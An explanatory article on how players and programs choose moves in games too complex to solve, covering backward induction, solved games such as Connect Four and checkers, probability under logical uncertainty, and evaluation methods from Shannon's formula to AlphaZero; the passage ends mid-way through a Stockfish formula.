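# Acting in games too complex to solve: how an agent chooses when the value of a position is unknown

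## What is the value of a game, and why is it often unknown?

In chess, Go, checkers and Connect Four, two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules bring every game to an end. Each position in such a game has a definite result under best play, whether or not anyone has worked it out. People have worked it out for Connect Four but not for chess or Go, although people and programs play both games very well. Game theorists, decision theorists and the builders of game-playing programs have all studied how a player can choose sensibly when nobody can compute the result.

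A *position* is all the information needed to determine what can happen next under the rules. In chess, this includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, listed five components: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects en passant captures), and how many moves have been made since the last capture or pawn move, because the game is a draw when that number reaches fifty. The *game tree* consists of all positions reachable from a starting position, connected by the moves between them.

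A game has *perfect information* if every player sees the whole position and all earlier moves, as in chess but not poker. A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. The *true value* of a position is the result when all sides play as well as possible from there. Chess has three possible results, which can be written from White's side as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

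### Working backward from the end

Suppose a tiny game lasts two moves. White goes left or right, Black picks one of two replies, and the game is over.

| White's move | Black's reply | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| left | a | draw (0) |
| left | b | win (+1) |
| right | c | win (+1) |
| right | d | loss (−1) |

We work backward from the end of the game. After left, Black can draw with a or lose with b, and takes the draw, so that position has the value 0. After right, Black can lose with c or win with d, and takes the win, so that position has the value −1. White prefers 0 to −1 and goes left, so the true value of the starting position is 0. White could win after either move, but only if Black blunders.

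Computing values from the end of the game towards its start is *backward induction*. The rule applied at each step, where one side picks the move with the highest value and the other the move with the lowest, is *minimax*. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, folds both into one definition by always measuring from the standpoint of the side to move. At the end of the game V(p) is simply the result. Everywhere else:

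V(p) = the largest −V(q), over all positions q that one legal move reaches from p.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's gain is the mover's loss. In the toy game, Black's value after left is the larger of 0 and −1, which is 0. After right, it is the larger of −1 and +1, which is +1. White's value at the start is then the larger of 0 and −1, which is 0.

In a finite game, every position has a value, however large the game tree is. Final positions have results, and any position whose successors all have values gets a value too, so the values can be worked out backward from the end of the game to the start. This is the modern proof of Zermelo's theorem, which for chess means that either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The theorem is named for a 1913 paper by the logician Ernst Zermelo, though MacTutor's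 *Mathematics and Chess* warns that later writers have credited him with claims he did not make and with backward induction, which he did not use.

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every position. A *Nash equilibrium*, which much of the later work depends on, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give the same result, and in a game like chess that result is the true value of the starting position.

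### A finite procedure that nobody can run

Shannon described backward induction for chess and then worked out what it would cost. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. Over a game of 40 moves on each side that makes 10¹²⁰ continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need, he wrote, over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (He was being kind to the machine. 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

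Shannon also considered a dictionary with one entry per position. Different orders of moves often reach the same position, so the dictionary would be far smaller than the list of continuations, but he still estimated that it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. John Tromp's 2021 estimate is about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. Shannon concluded that the theorem that chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with perfect play was, for practical purposes, "of the nature of an existence theorem".

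A large game can still be easy to solve. Fraenkel (1996), in *Combinatorial Games*, puts chess in the same family as Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives a complete solution of Nim in a few lines, and it requires no looking ahead. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against best play; otherwise that player can force a win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. In a later article, Fraenkel points out that Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, and he asks whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. Shannon had thought this improbable because the rules of chess are so arbitrary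 and complicated.

Complexity theorists have partly answered this by studying how the work grows as the board grows. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved the result stated in the title of their 1981 paper, *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. J. M. Robson proved a matching result for Go in 1983. So no shortcut like the one for Nim can work for every position on every size of board.

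The theorem describes how quickly the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't prove that ordinary chess is unsolvable. A rate of growth gives no useful lower bound for a single case. For example, 2ⁿ grows exponentially, but at n = 8 it is only 256. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, and once somebody had filled in Shannon's dictionary, each answer would take one look-up. The theorem also concerns the worst case. The positions that make generalised chess hard may be very different from those that arise from the usual starting position, whose value could have a comparatively short proof.

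Fraenkel and Lichtenstein dropped the fifty-move rule. With a rule of that kind, a program can decide who wins using memory that grows only modestly with the size of the board, and nobody has proved that every problem of that type needs exponential time. 8 by 8 chess remains unsolved because the known methods are much too slow and nobody has a better one.

### Knowing the result without knowing how to play

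Researchers distinguish three levels of solution for a game. An *ultra-weak* solution gives only the value of the starting position. A *weak* solution adds a strategy, usable on real computers, that achieves this value from the start. A *strong* solution gives the value and a best move for every position that legal play can reach, including positions that arise only through bad play.

Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to join their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. John Nash used the following argument, known as strategy stealing.

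1. Hex has no draws: on a full board exactly one player has a connection. By Zermelo's theorem, then, one of the two players can force a win.
2. Suppose it is the second player, who has a winning strategy S.
3. The first player puts a stone anywhere, then ignores it and plays as if she were the second player, answering every move according to S. The board is the same for both sides, so S works for her too.
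4. At some point S may prescribe the cell where her extra stone already stands. She then has the stone she needs there, so she puts a new one on any free cell, and that becomes the extra stone.
5. An extra stone never does harm in Hex. It can only help its owner's chain or block the opponent's. So the first player wins by following S.
6. But S was supposed to win for the second player, and both cannot win the same game. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and the first player has one.

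This argument proves that the first player has a winning opening move on any diamond-shaped board with equal sides, but it doesn't show which move wins or how to play afterward. The only strategy it uses is S, which it proves does not exist. To find actual winning strategies, people have had to analyze each board size separately by computer. Henderson, Arneson and Hayward solved all the opening moves on the 8 by 8 board in 2009.

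Shannon used much the same argument for a version of chess in which a player may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, also with no winning move. So White can at least draw. The proof does not carry over to real chess, where passing is not allowed and a player in some positions loses only because they have to move.

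### A strategy from the start

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, proving that it is a draw with best play. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof took only around 10¹⁴ calculations, done over 18 years on as many as 200 desktop computers at a time. Such a gap is typical of weak solutions. A proof that White can at least draw needs only one good move for White in each position it reaches, along with every possible reply by Black. It can ignore the positions that White's chosen moves avoid. Proving that the game is a draw requires the same proof for Black. If the search always tries the best move first, the work falls to about the square root of the full tree, according to a classical result that Takizawa cites. For chess, that would reduce Shannon's 10¹²⁰ to 10⁶⁰, which is still infeasible.

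Othello may also have been solved. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced a weak solution on the full 8 by 8 board, which has an estimated 10²⁸ positions, and the result is again a draw. Takizawa started from the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares and had a strong Othello program called Edax estimate the value of each. He then selected 2,587 positions that would together prove a draw from the start if their estimates were right. To check the estimates, he searched down to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax could solve exactly. When an exact result contradicted an estimate, he corrected the estimate and selected a new set of positions. The whole search visited about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Much of that effort went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, since a proof cannot skip a position just because it looks decided.

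The Othello result may not yet be established. *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the theorist's blog Computational Complexity, welcomed the result but acknowledged that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified it. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (Yamana, 2024), an explainer for the Information Processing Society of Japan, also warned that the result had not been peer reviewed or replicated at the time of writing.

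John Kominek raised the most specific doubt about the proof in ernest's thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), on a forum for chess programmers. He asked whether Takizawa's changes to Edax had removed every shortcut that might overlook a good move, since even one would invalidate the proof. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the altered code and approved it. He said the change affects the search's speed but not its correctness.

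That answers Kominek well, but only for one component of the proof. The proof also depends on the 1.5 billion separate results, and Takizawa does not rule out hardware faults, though he thinks one is extremely unlikely to overturn the draw. He has published the raw output so others can check it. Expert players had long expected a draw. The computation makes it reasonable to conclude that Othello is very probably drawn, although no outsider was known to have repeated the work by early 2024.

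Takizawa also concedes that his result is "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, partly because Edax still takes a long time on some positions. His program never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake, which is a limitation of weak solutions generally.

### A strategy from every position

Connect Four has been strongly solved. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. James Allen and Victor Allis showed independently in 1988 that the first player can force a win. The game has about 4.53 × 10¹² positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). Böck (2025) produced a table with the value of every position in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*.

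His program first collects all positions that can occur after one disc, two discs and so on up to 42, when the grid is full. It then works backward through whole sets of positions at once, a form of backward induction. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a draw if no move wins but some move leads to a draw, and otherwise a loss. The program stores these sets as branching diagrams of yes-or-no questions. Many positions share the same branches, so the finished table takes only 89.6 gigabytes, about a sixth of a bit per position. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core. With best play on both sides, the first player starts in the centre and wins with the 41st disc.

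Böck notes that Connect Four was "effectively" strongly solved well before 2025, because John Tromp had already stored the value of every position eight discs into the game, and a search can find the value of any later position in seconds. Böck added the complete table.

Takizawa's later paper defines a *semi-strong* solution, a level between weak and strong that covers every position that can arise while at least one player makes no mistakes. These are the only positions a perfect player will meet. For Connect Four, this set of positions is 9,074 times smaller than the published strong solution. Takizawa completed a semi-strong solution of Othello on a reduced 6 by 6 board, whereas an attempt to list all reachable positions filled the available storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions.

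Chess has been strongly solved only for positions with few pieces left, and *tablebases* store the true values of these positions. The method for building them resembles Böck's, except that chess pieces can move back and forth, so the positions can't simply be ordered by move number. The program lists every arrangement of, say, king and rook against king. It marks checkmates as lost for the side to move and stalemates as drawn. It then marks a position as won if some move reaches a lost position, and as lost if every move reaches a won position, repeating this until a full pass adds no new marks. The remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to positions in other tables, so those tables have to be built first.

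Tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces, including the two kings. The first public set, from 2012, took up around 140 terabytes, and the later Syzygy format reduced this to a little over 18, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free version. In one seven-piece position, White needs 549 moves to force checkmate (ignoring the fifty-move rule), and no chess program finds the win without the table.

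Chess starts with 32 pieces, and tablebases for positions with just eight are only partly complete. Lichess' *Op1* announced 63 tebibytes of tables, made with the physicist Marc Bourzutschky, that cover a large share of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* puts the full set at more than 700 terabytes. De Man has written a program that could in principle generate the full set on ordinary hardware, but he does not expect the job to be finished before the end of 2030, as he wrote under the name syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. In the same thread, Koistinen (2026) estimated that computing White's wins alone would take about three years on 150 large disks, but de Man thought the time allowed per table was far too optimistic.

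### The agent's problem

Shannon imagined a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B. They draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them resigns or they agree on a draw. They don't need to make a move because they can work out the result from the rules alone.

An ordinary player, human or program, knows the same rules perfectly. In the middle of a chess game, that player has every fact about the position, and nothing is left to chance. But the player doesn't know all the consequences of those facts, and finding them would take more computation than any machine can do. Such a player is a *bounded agent*, meaning it has too little time, memory or computing power to find the position's true value. It has to move before the clock runs out, so it acts on an *estimate* of that value instead.

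## What does a chance of winning mean when the result is already fixed?

Players often state their estimate of a position as a chance of winning. A commentator might give White 70 percent, and many chess programs display a similar figure beside the board. But the position already has a true value, and chess involves no random events. If White can force a win, in what sense is the chance 70 percent rather than 100?

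Let W be the claim that White can force a win from the starting position of chess. The rules alone make W true or false, although nobody knows which.

Probability theory, applied to claims, has three axioms. No claim has a probability below 0. A logical truth has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. From these it follows that if A implies B, A cannot be more probable than B:

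1. A and not-B cannot both be true, so P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B), which is at most 1.
2. "B or not-B" is a logical truth, so P(not-B) = 1 − P(B).
3. Putting these together, P(A) ≤ P(B).

Logically equivalent claims imply each other, so they must have equal probability. Let R stand for the rules of chess. The agent is certain of them, so P(R) = 1. If W is true, R implies W, so P(W) = 1. If W is false, R implies not-W, so P(W) = 0. An agent that knows the rules and obeys the axioms therefore cannot give W a probability of 0.7.

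*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from arithmetic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a reasoner who obeys the axioms of probability must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent must be certain of every logical consequence of what it is certain of. This is a problem for a bounded agent because "logical truth" and "cannot both be true" refer to what is true, not to what the agent has worked out. The agent might correctly guess that W is false, but it would have to be right about every position it met, and certain enough each time to bet everything it owned against a penny. Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, defend logical omniscience as a standard for ideal agents that real agents fall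 short of. That may be correct, but it doesn't help a chess player choose a move, because the only way to follow the standard is to solve chess.

### Three readings of an estimate

The figure of 70 percent can stand for quite different things. Take an ending in which White has a rook and a bishop against Black's rook, and suppose the tablebase lists the position as a draw. Suppose also that human defenders lose it 70 percent of the time and draw it otherwise. (That figure is made up for the example.)

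An estimate may be a *degree of belief about the true value*. Before looking at the tablebase, a player might think it 40 percent likely that White can force a win. Once the tablebase shows that White can't, she should lower this to 0. How often people lose the position as Black is irrelevant, because the true value is the result when both sides play perfectly.

It may instead be the *expected score between two specified players*. If a win for White counts as +1 and a draw as 0, White's expected score against a human defender is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Against a defender who consults the tablebase, it is at most 0. Anyone can measure the expected score by having the two players play the position many times, but it depends on the players as much as on the position. It can also be lower than the result of perfect play. Two programs playing without the tablebase would probably draw the seven-piece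 position that White can win in 549 moves.

The number a program gives a position may also be a *number that only ranks moves*. A program might score our drawn ending 250 and another position 180, and White would choose the move that leads to 250. Any rescaling that keeps the order produces the same choice, so 250 is not the probability of any result. Such numbers become unreliable when an agent has to average them. If one move leads to a position scored 5 and another leads to a coin toss between positions scored 0 and 9, the coin toss averages 4.5, so the agent prefers the 5. Squaring every score keeps the three positions in the same order, but the agent now prefers the coin toss, because it averages 40.5 and the other move scores 25.

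Treating a chance of winning as an expected score resolves the puzzle for human players, because they vary from one game to the next. But two programs that always respond to the same position in the same way will play the same game every time. The result follows logically from their code and the rules, so an agent that knew the code and obeyed the axioms of probability would again have to answer 0 or 1. Under either reading, a bounded agent needs some way of being uncertain about a calculation it has not finished.

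### Probabilities that change through thought

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, no amount of thinking will reveal the output, and we have to look at the coin. But the program might instead work out whether a remote digit of π is even, which we could also do by thinking if we had the time. Our uncertainty about the true value of a chess position is entirely of this second kind.

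The statistician I. J. Good pointed out the conflict with the axioms in 1950. In 1977, writing about computer chess, he used the name *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking, without any new observation.

Suppose a player with White has one minute left and can either exchange queens, which looks safe, or sacrifice a bishop, which might force checkmate. At first glance she puts the chance that the sacrifice wins by force at 0.3 (these numbers are also invented). After twenty seconds she has found that two of Black's three defences fail, so she raises her estimate to 0.6. At forty seconds she sees that the third holds and lowers it to 0. The board has not changed, and she has observed nothing new.

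In Good's terms, each of these figures can be reasonable when she holds it, which improves on the view that every figure except 0 was a mistake from the start. He also proposed a rule for weighing the benefit of further thought against the time and effort it takes. But she can't use dynamic probability to work out why she should start at 0.3 rather than 0.1, or how much two failed defences should change her estimate.

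It is also unclear which laws a chance of winning should obey when the result is already fixed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats a point from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, that estimates made under a time limit cannot obey the standard axioms. It criticises later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality, including one by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass in 2011, because the agent still uses probability for the outputs of unfinished computations.

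In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking had suggested solving this problem by applying the axioms of probability only as far as the agent's logical knowledge reaches. A claim must have probability 1 if the agent *knows* it is a logical truth, and the probability that one of two claims is true must equal the sum of their probabilities if the agent *knows* they exclude each other.

His case for this depends on the usual defence of the axioms, the Dutch book argument. If a person's probabilities break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer her bets that each look fair to her but together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose White can force a win from some position, and a player puts the probability of that at 0.6. She will accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if White can force a win, so she is certain to lose 40 cents. But only a bookmaker who has solved the position can know to buy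 the ticket rather than sell it. If we count everything the player has not ruled out as possible, her loss is no longer certain.

A player might instead put 0.6 on a win, 0.3 on a draw and 0.3 on a loss. She knows that exactly one of these is the true value, yet she would pay $1.20 for three tickets, one on each result, that together return $1. This mistake is easy to see, and Hacking's version still forbids it. Daniel Garber developed the idea in 1983. In 2018 Robbie Williams applied it to a defence of the axioms based on how accurate a person's probabilities are rather than how she would bet.

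With a minute left, our player can use this to check her estimates. She knows that the sacrifice wins only if all three defences fail. If she thinks the third has an even chance of holding, she cannot give the sacrifice more than a 0.5 chance of winning. But she could give it 0.5 or 0.01 without breaking any rule. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms until someone has proved an implication does not settle what the probabilities should be before then.

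### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

"Logical Induction" proposes judging probabilities by whether anyone could make money from them. For each mathematical sentence there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. Traders study past prices and place orders, and on day n each may use computing time that grows only as a polynomial in n (such as n² or n⁵, but not 2ⁿ).

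A trader *exploits* the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed amount while its gains can grow without limit. Each day, these gains and losses are calculated under every outcome that the proofs published so far have not ruled out. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most about t times 50 cents, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call the limit on losses "finite risk tolerance" in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

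The main theorem is that a computer can generate such prices. The algorithm lists all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and each day combines more of them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit.

Orders and prices depend on each other. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

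Several guarantees follow, mostly by showing how a trader would profit if they failed:

- Every price settles down eventually. If one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit the prices obey the ordinary axioms, so that theorems cost $1 and the prices of exclusive claims add up.
- The market learns patterns long before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can list a series of true and provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof takes vastly longer than n days to appear.
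- If no efficient method can predict which digits of π are 7s, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Imagine a program that produces one chess position a day, on larger and larger boards. If White can force a win in all of them, a logical inductor will learn to assign each new win a probability near 1, possibly long before anyone could search the position. If White can force a win in 70 percent of them, and the wins look random to every efficient method, the probability will approach 70 percent. A degree of belief in a fixed result therefore means the long-run frequency of that result across the sequence, when no efficient calculation can find a further pattern.

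Even a good forecaster may look bad for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues construct sentences in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a batch are true. The right probability for each sentence is 50 percent, yet a billion in a row may turn out true. Chess positions can be connected in the same way. If a thousand endings all depend on whether the same defensive set-up holds, a sensible player will be right or wrong about all of them together, so her results on those endings should count as one prediction.

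The criterion permits any price for a single position at a single moment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. This is because finitely many bad prices lead only to finite losses, and the criterion prohibits only unlimited ones. Our player, who has one minute to make one decision, could price the sacrifice at 0.99 or 0.01 and still match the first day of some logical inductor.

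No computable formula gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of $1. If one existed, we could test whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after that day. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no such general test exists. This result covers mathematics as a whole and doesn't rule out a bound for chess, where a finite computation settles every question, but nobody has offered a useful one.

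Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

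### Learning which advice to follow

Our player also has to choose a move, which takes more than a price. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices. In its simplest case, one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for sure. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose. Nobody can compute it, and most people would say a sensible agent takes the 0.6.

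Another objection to logical omniscience is that it can lead to contradiction. Suppose option A pays ½, and option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will choose A, then B pays 1, so it should choose B. If it will choose B, then B pays 0, so it should choose A. Games have the same elements, since each player tries to predict the other and may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

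Their theory covers an agent that faces one decision after another, receiving a reward between 0 and 1 each time. With each choice the agent states an estimate of the reward. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
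2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason for rejecting it. It has to follow the hypothesis's advice in some rounds, again and again, and the total shortfall of rewards against promises in those rounds must grow without limit.

The bet on π shows how these work together. In round t the agent chooses between the 2ᵗth binary digit of π and a sure payment x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis recommends taking x and promises x. This promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, following this recommendation earns ½ on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must also rise to at least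 about ½. By the first condition, the agent must actually earn what it estimates. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below ½ and the sure payment when x is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A similar argument shows that the agent learns to take the sure ½ in the contradictory case.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small, shrinking allowances ensure that even a hypothesis with little money eventually gets another trial. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount is not enough in general.

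Garrabrant found in 2017 that an agent cannot simply use a logical inductor's prices to choose the option with the highest expected reward, because it needs to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The market learns from claims that get settled, and the reward from a rejected option is never revealed. Choosing at random occasionally would solve this, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that rationality should require an agent to randomise. Their criterion uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives.

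In games, the theory implies that each such agent eventually averages at least its *maximin*, the best result it can guarantee with one fixed strategy. Its average can be almost anything above that level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the current round.

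Suppose two such agents play chess repeatedly, treating each complete strategy as one option and counting a draw as ½. If chess is a draw under perfect play, each agent has a strategy that guarantees at least ½, so each must average at least ½ in the long run. Their scores add up to 1 in every game, so each averages exactly ½, which is the true value. The list of complete strategies is finite, so its length does not matter in the limit, but no real player could play enough games to work through it.

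The guarantee is weaker in games where it helps to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player who always shows the same side can lose every time, so the maximin is 0. The theorem therefore allows long-run averages of about 0.9 for one player and 0.1 for the other, although either could expect ½ by tossing the coin.

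This theory also doesn't give the player with one minute left a figure for the bishop sacrifice. Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could show how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, and that their agent is not guaranteed to bet sensibly "out-of-the-box". Chess also fits their set-up awkwardly, because the reward comes at the end of the game, not after each move.

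The theory is more useful to her if she has played many games. She may know a rule such as "sacrifice when the king has no defenders nearby", and she may remember how often it led to the predicted result. Under the second condition, she should try such a rule repeatedly and compare the results with the prediction, rather than dismiss it after one failure or keep trusting it because it sounds convincing. Her minute is then enough to recognise the kind of position and apply a rule she has already tested.

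## How does an agent estimate the value of a position?

Most chess players carry a simple rule in their heads: a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Shannon turned this rule into a formula in his 1950 paper. It is an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives a position an estimate without looking at later moves. The estimate is White's score minus Black's, where each side's score is

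200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns that the side has. D, S and I are the numbers of three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file), backward (too far behind its neighbours for them to protect it) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). M is the number of legal moves.

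Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, but we count Black's moves as if it were Black's turn.

| Feature | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +5 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 29 | −0.9 |

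The total is −5.4, so by this formula White is more than five pawns behind. In fact, White wins immediately by moving the rook to e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

If Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead of h7, the king gains a move and the pawn loses one, so Black still has 29 legal moves. The other counts don't change either, so the score is still −5.4. But the king can now escape to h7, and Black should win with a queen and an extra pawn against a rook.

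Shannon knew about this problem. He meant the formula for quiet positions, where there are no captures or threats to resolve. He also combined it with looking ahead, which finds a checkmate in one move, and he described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his rough estimates.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had his checkers program find its own weights. The program he described in 1959 used a formula like Shannon's, with 16 features in use and 22 in reserve. It scored each position it met twice, once directly from the formula and once by looking several moves ahead and applying the formula there. Samuel treated the second score as more reliable. If it was higher, the formula had scored the position too low, so the features that favoured the program in that position deserved more weight and those that counted against it deserved less. The program tracked how well each feature correlated with these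 corrections and set the weights accordingly. If a feature repeatedly had the weakest correlation, the program swapped it for one in the reserve.

This method makes estimates consistent with each other, but not necessarily right. A formula that scored every position 0 would be perfectly consistent. Samuel guarded against this by not letting the program change the weight it gave to being ahead in pieces. By his account, the program became a better-than-average player, although it sometimes got worse with practice. When a new version kept losing, he reset its largest adjustable weight to zero.

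### Playing the game out

Someone who understands the game has to think of the features, but Bruce Abramson's *expected-outcome model*, from the late 1980s, needs only the rules. It defines a position's estimated value as the average result when both sides choose random legal moves until the game ends. A program approximates this by averaging the results of many such random continuations, called *playouts*.

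If the results range from −1 to +1, the typical sampling error after n playouts is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 playouts and 0.01 after 10,000. More playouts give a more precise average for random play, but they don't correct for the difference between random play and best play. Suppose White can take a guaranteed draw or make a move to which Black has ten replies, nine of which lose immediately and one of which wins. The average result of White's move is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which looks much better than the draw, but its true value is −1 because Black's best reply wins.

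How much this matters depends on how far a mistake sets a player back. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) analyses an artificial game in which every inferior move sets its player back by the same amount. Random players make as many of these mistakes after a good first move as after a bad one, so on average the good move's advantage lasts until the end of the game. With enough playouts, a program almost always finds the good move.

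In some games, one slip reverses the result. In the simplest version, every position offers two moves, and a player who is winning always has one move that keeps the win and one that gives it away. Suppose White is winning. After the good move and a reply by Black, White is still winning in every possible position, compared with half of them after the bad move and a reply. After one more move by each side, these shares are 75 and 62.5 percent, and after another they are about 69 and 66 percent, with both approaching two thirds. After ten more moves by each side, the difference is less than one in a million, too small to detect with any practical number of playouts.

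Programmers usually make playouts less random by adding simple rules, such as saving stones that the opponent is about to capture. Nobody had found a good formula for estimating the value of a Go position, and for about a decade before 2016 the best Go programs relied on such playouts.

### Learning from finished games

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its estimates by playing chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi against itself. It stores what it learns in a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe the training in enough detail to rebuild it:

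1. The network starts with no knowledge of good play. For any position it returns a value between −1 and +1 and a probability for each legal move.
2. The program plays games against itself. It chooses each move by a search that uses both outputs.
3. After each game, the program labels every position +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the values move closer to these labels, and the move probabilities move closer to how often the search tried each move.
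5. The program plays new games with the adjusted network, and the cycle repeats.

The network cannot match every label, because similar positions lead to different results. Suppose the player to move won 70 percent of the games from a certain type of position and lost the rest. Training minimises the squared difference between value and label, so the best single value v is the average label, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The formula (v + 1)/2 converts this back to a chance of winning, 0.7. The value is an expected score between two copies of the program, so a won position is labelled −1 if the player to move then blunders and loses.

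Zhou and Riis give an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. White can sacrifice the queen and checkmate on the next move. Before any search, Leela's network gave the sacrifice a value of 0.588, or a 79.4 percent chance of winning, and assigned a higher probability to a different move. The search found the checkmate after examining 15 positions.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, displays its estimates in pawns and can convert them into rates of winning, drawing and losing. Its developers fit a curve to the results of many games that Stockfish played against itself. If x is the displayed score, the curve has this form:

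win rate = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/w))

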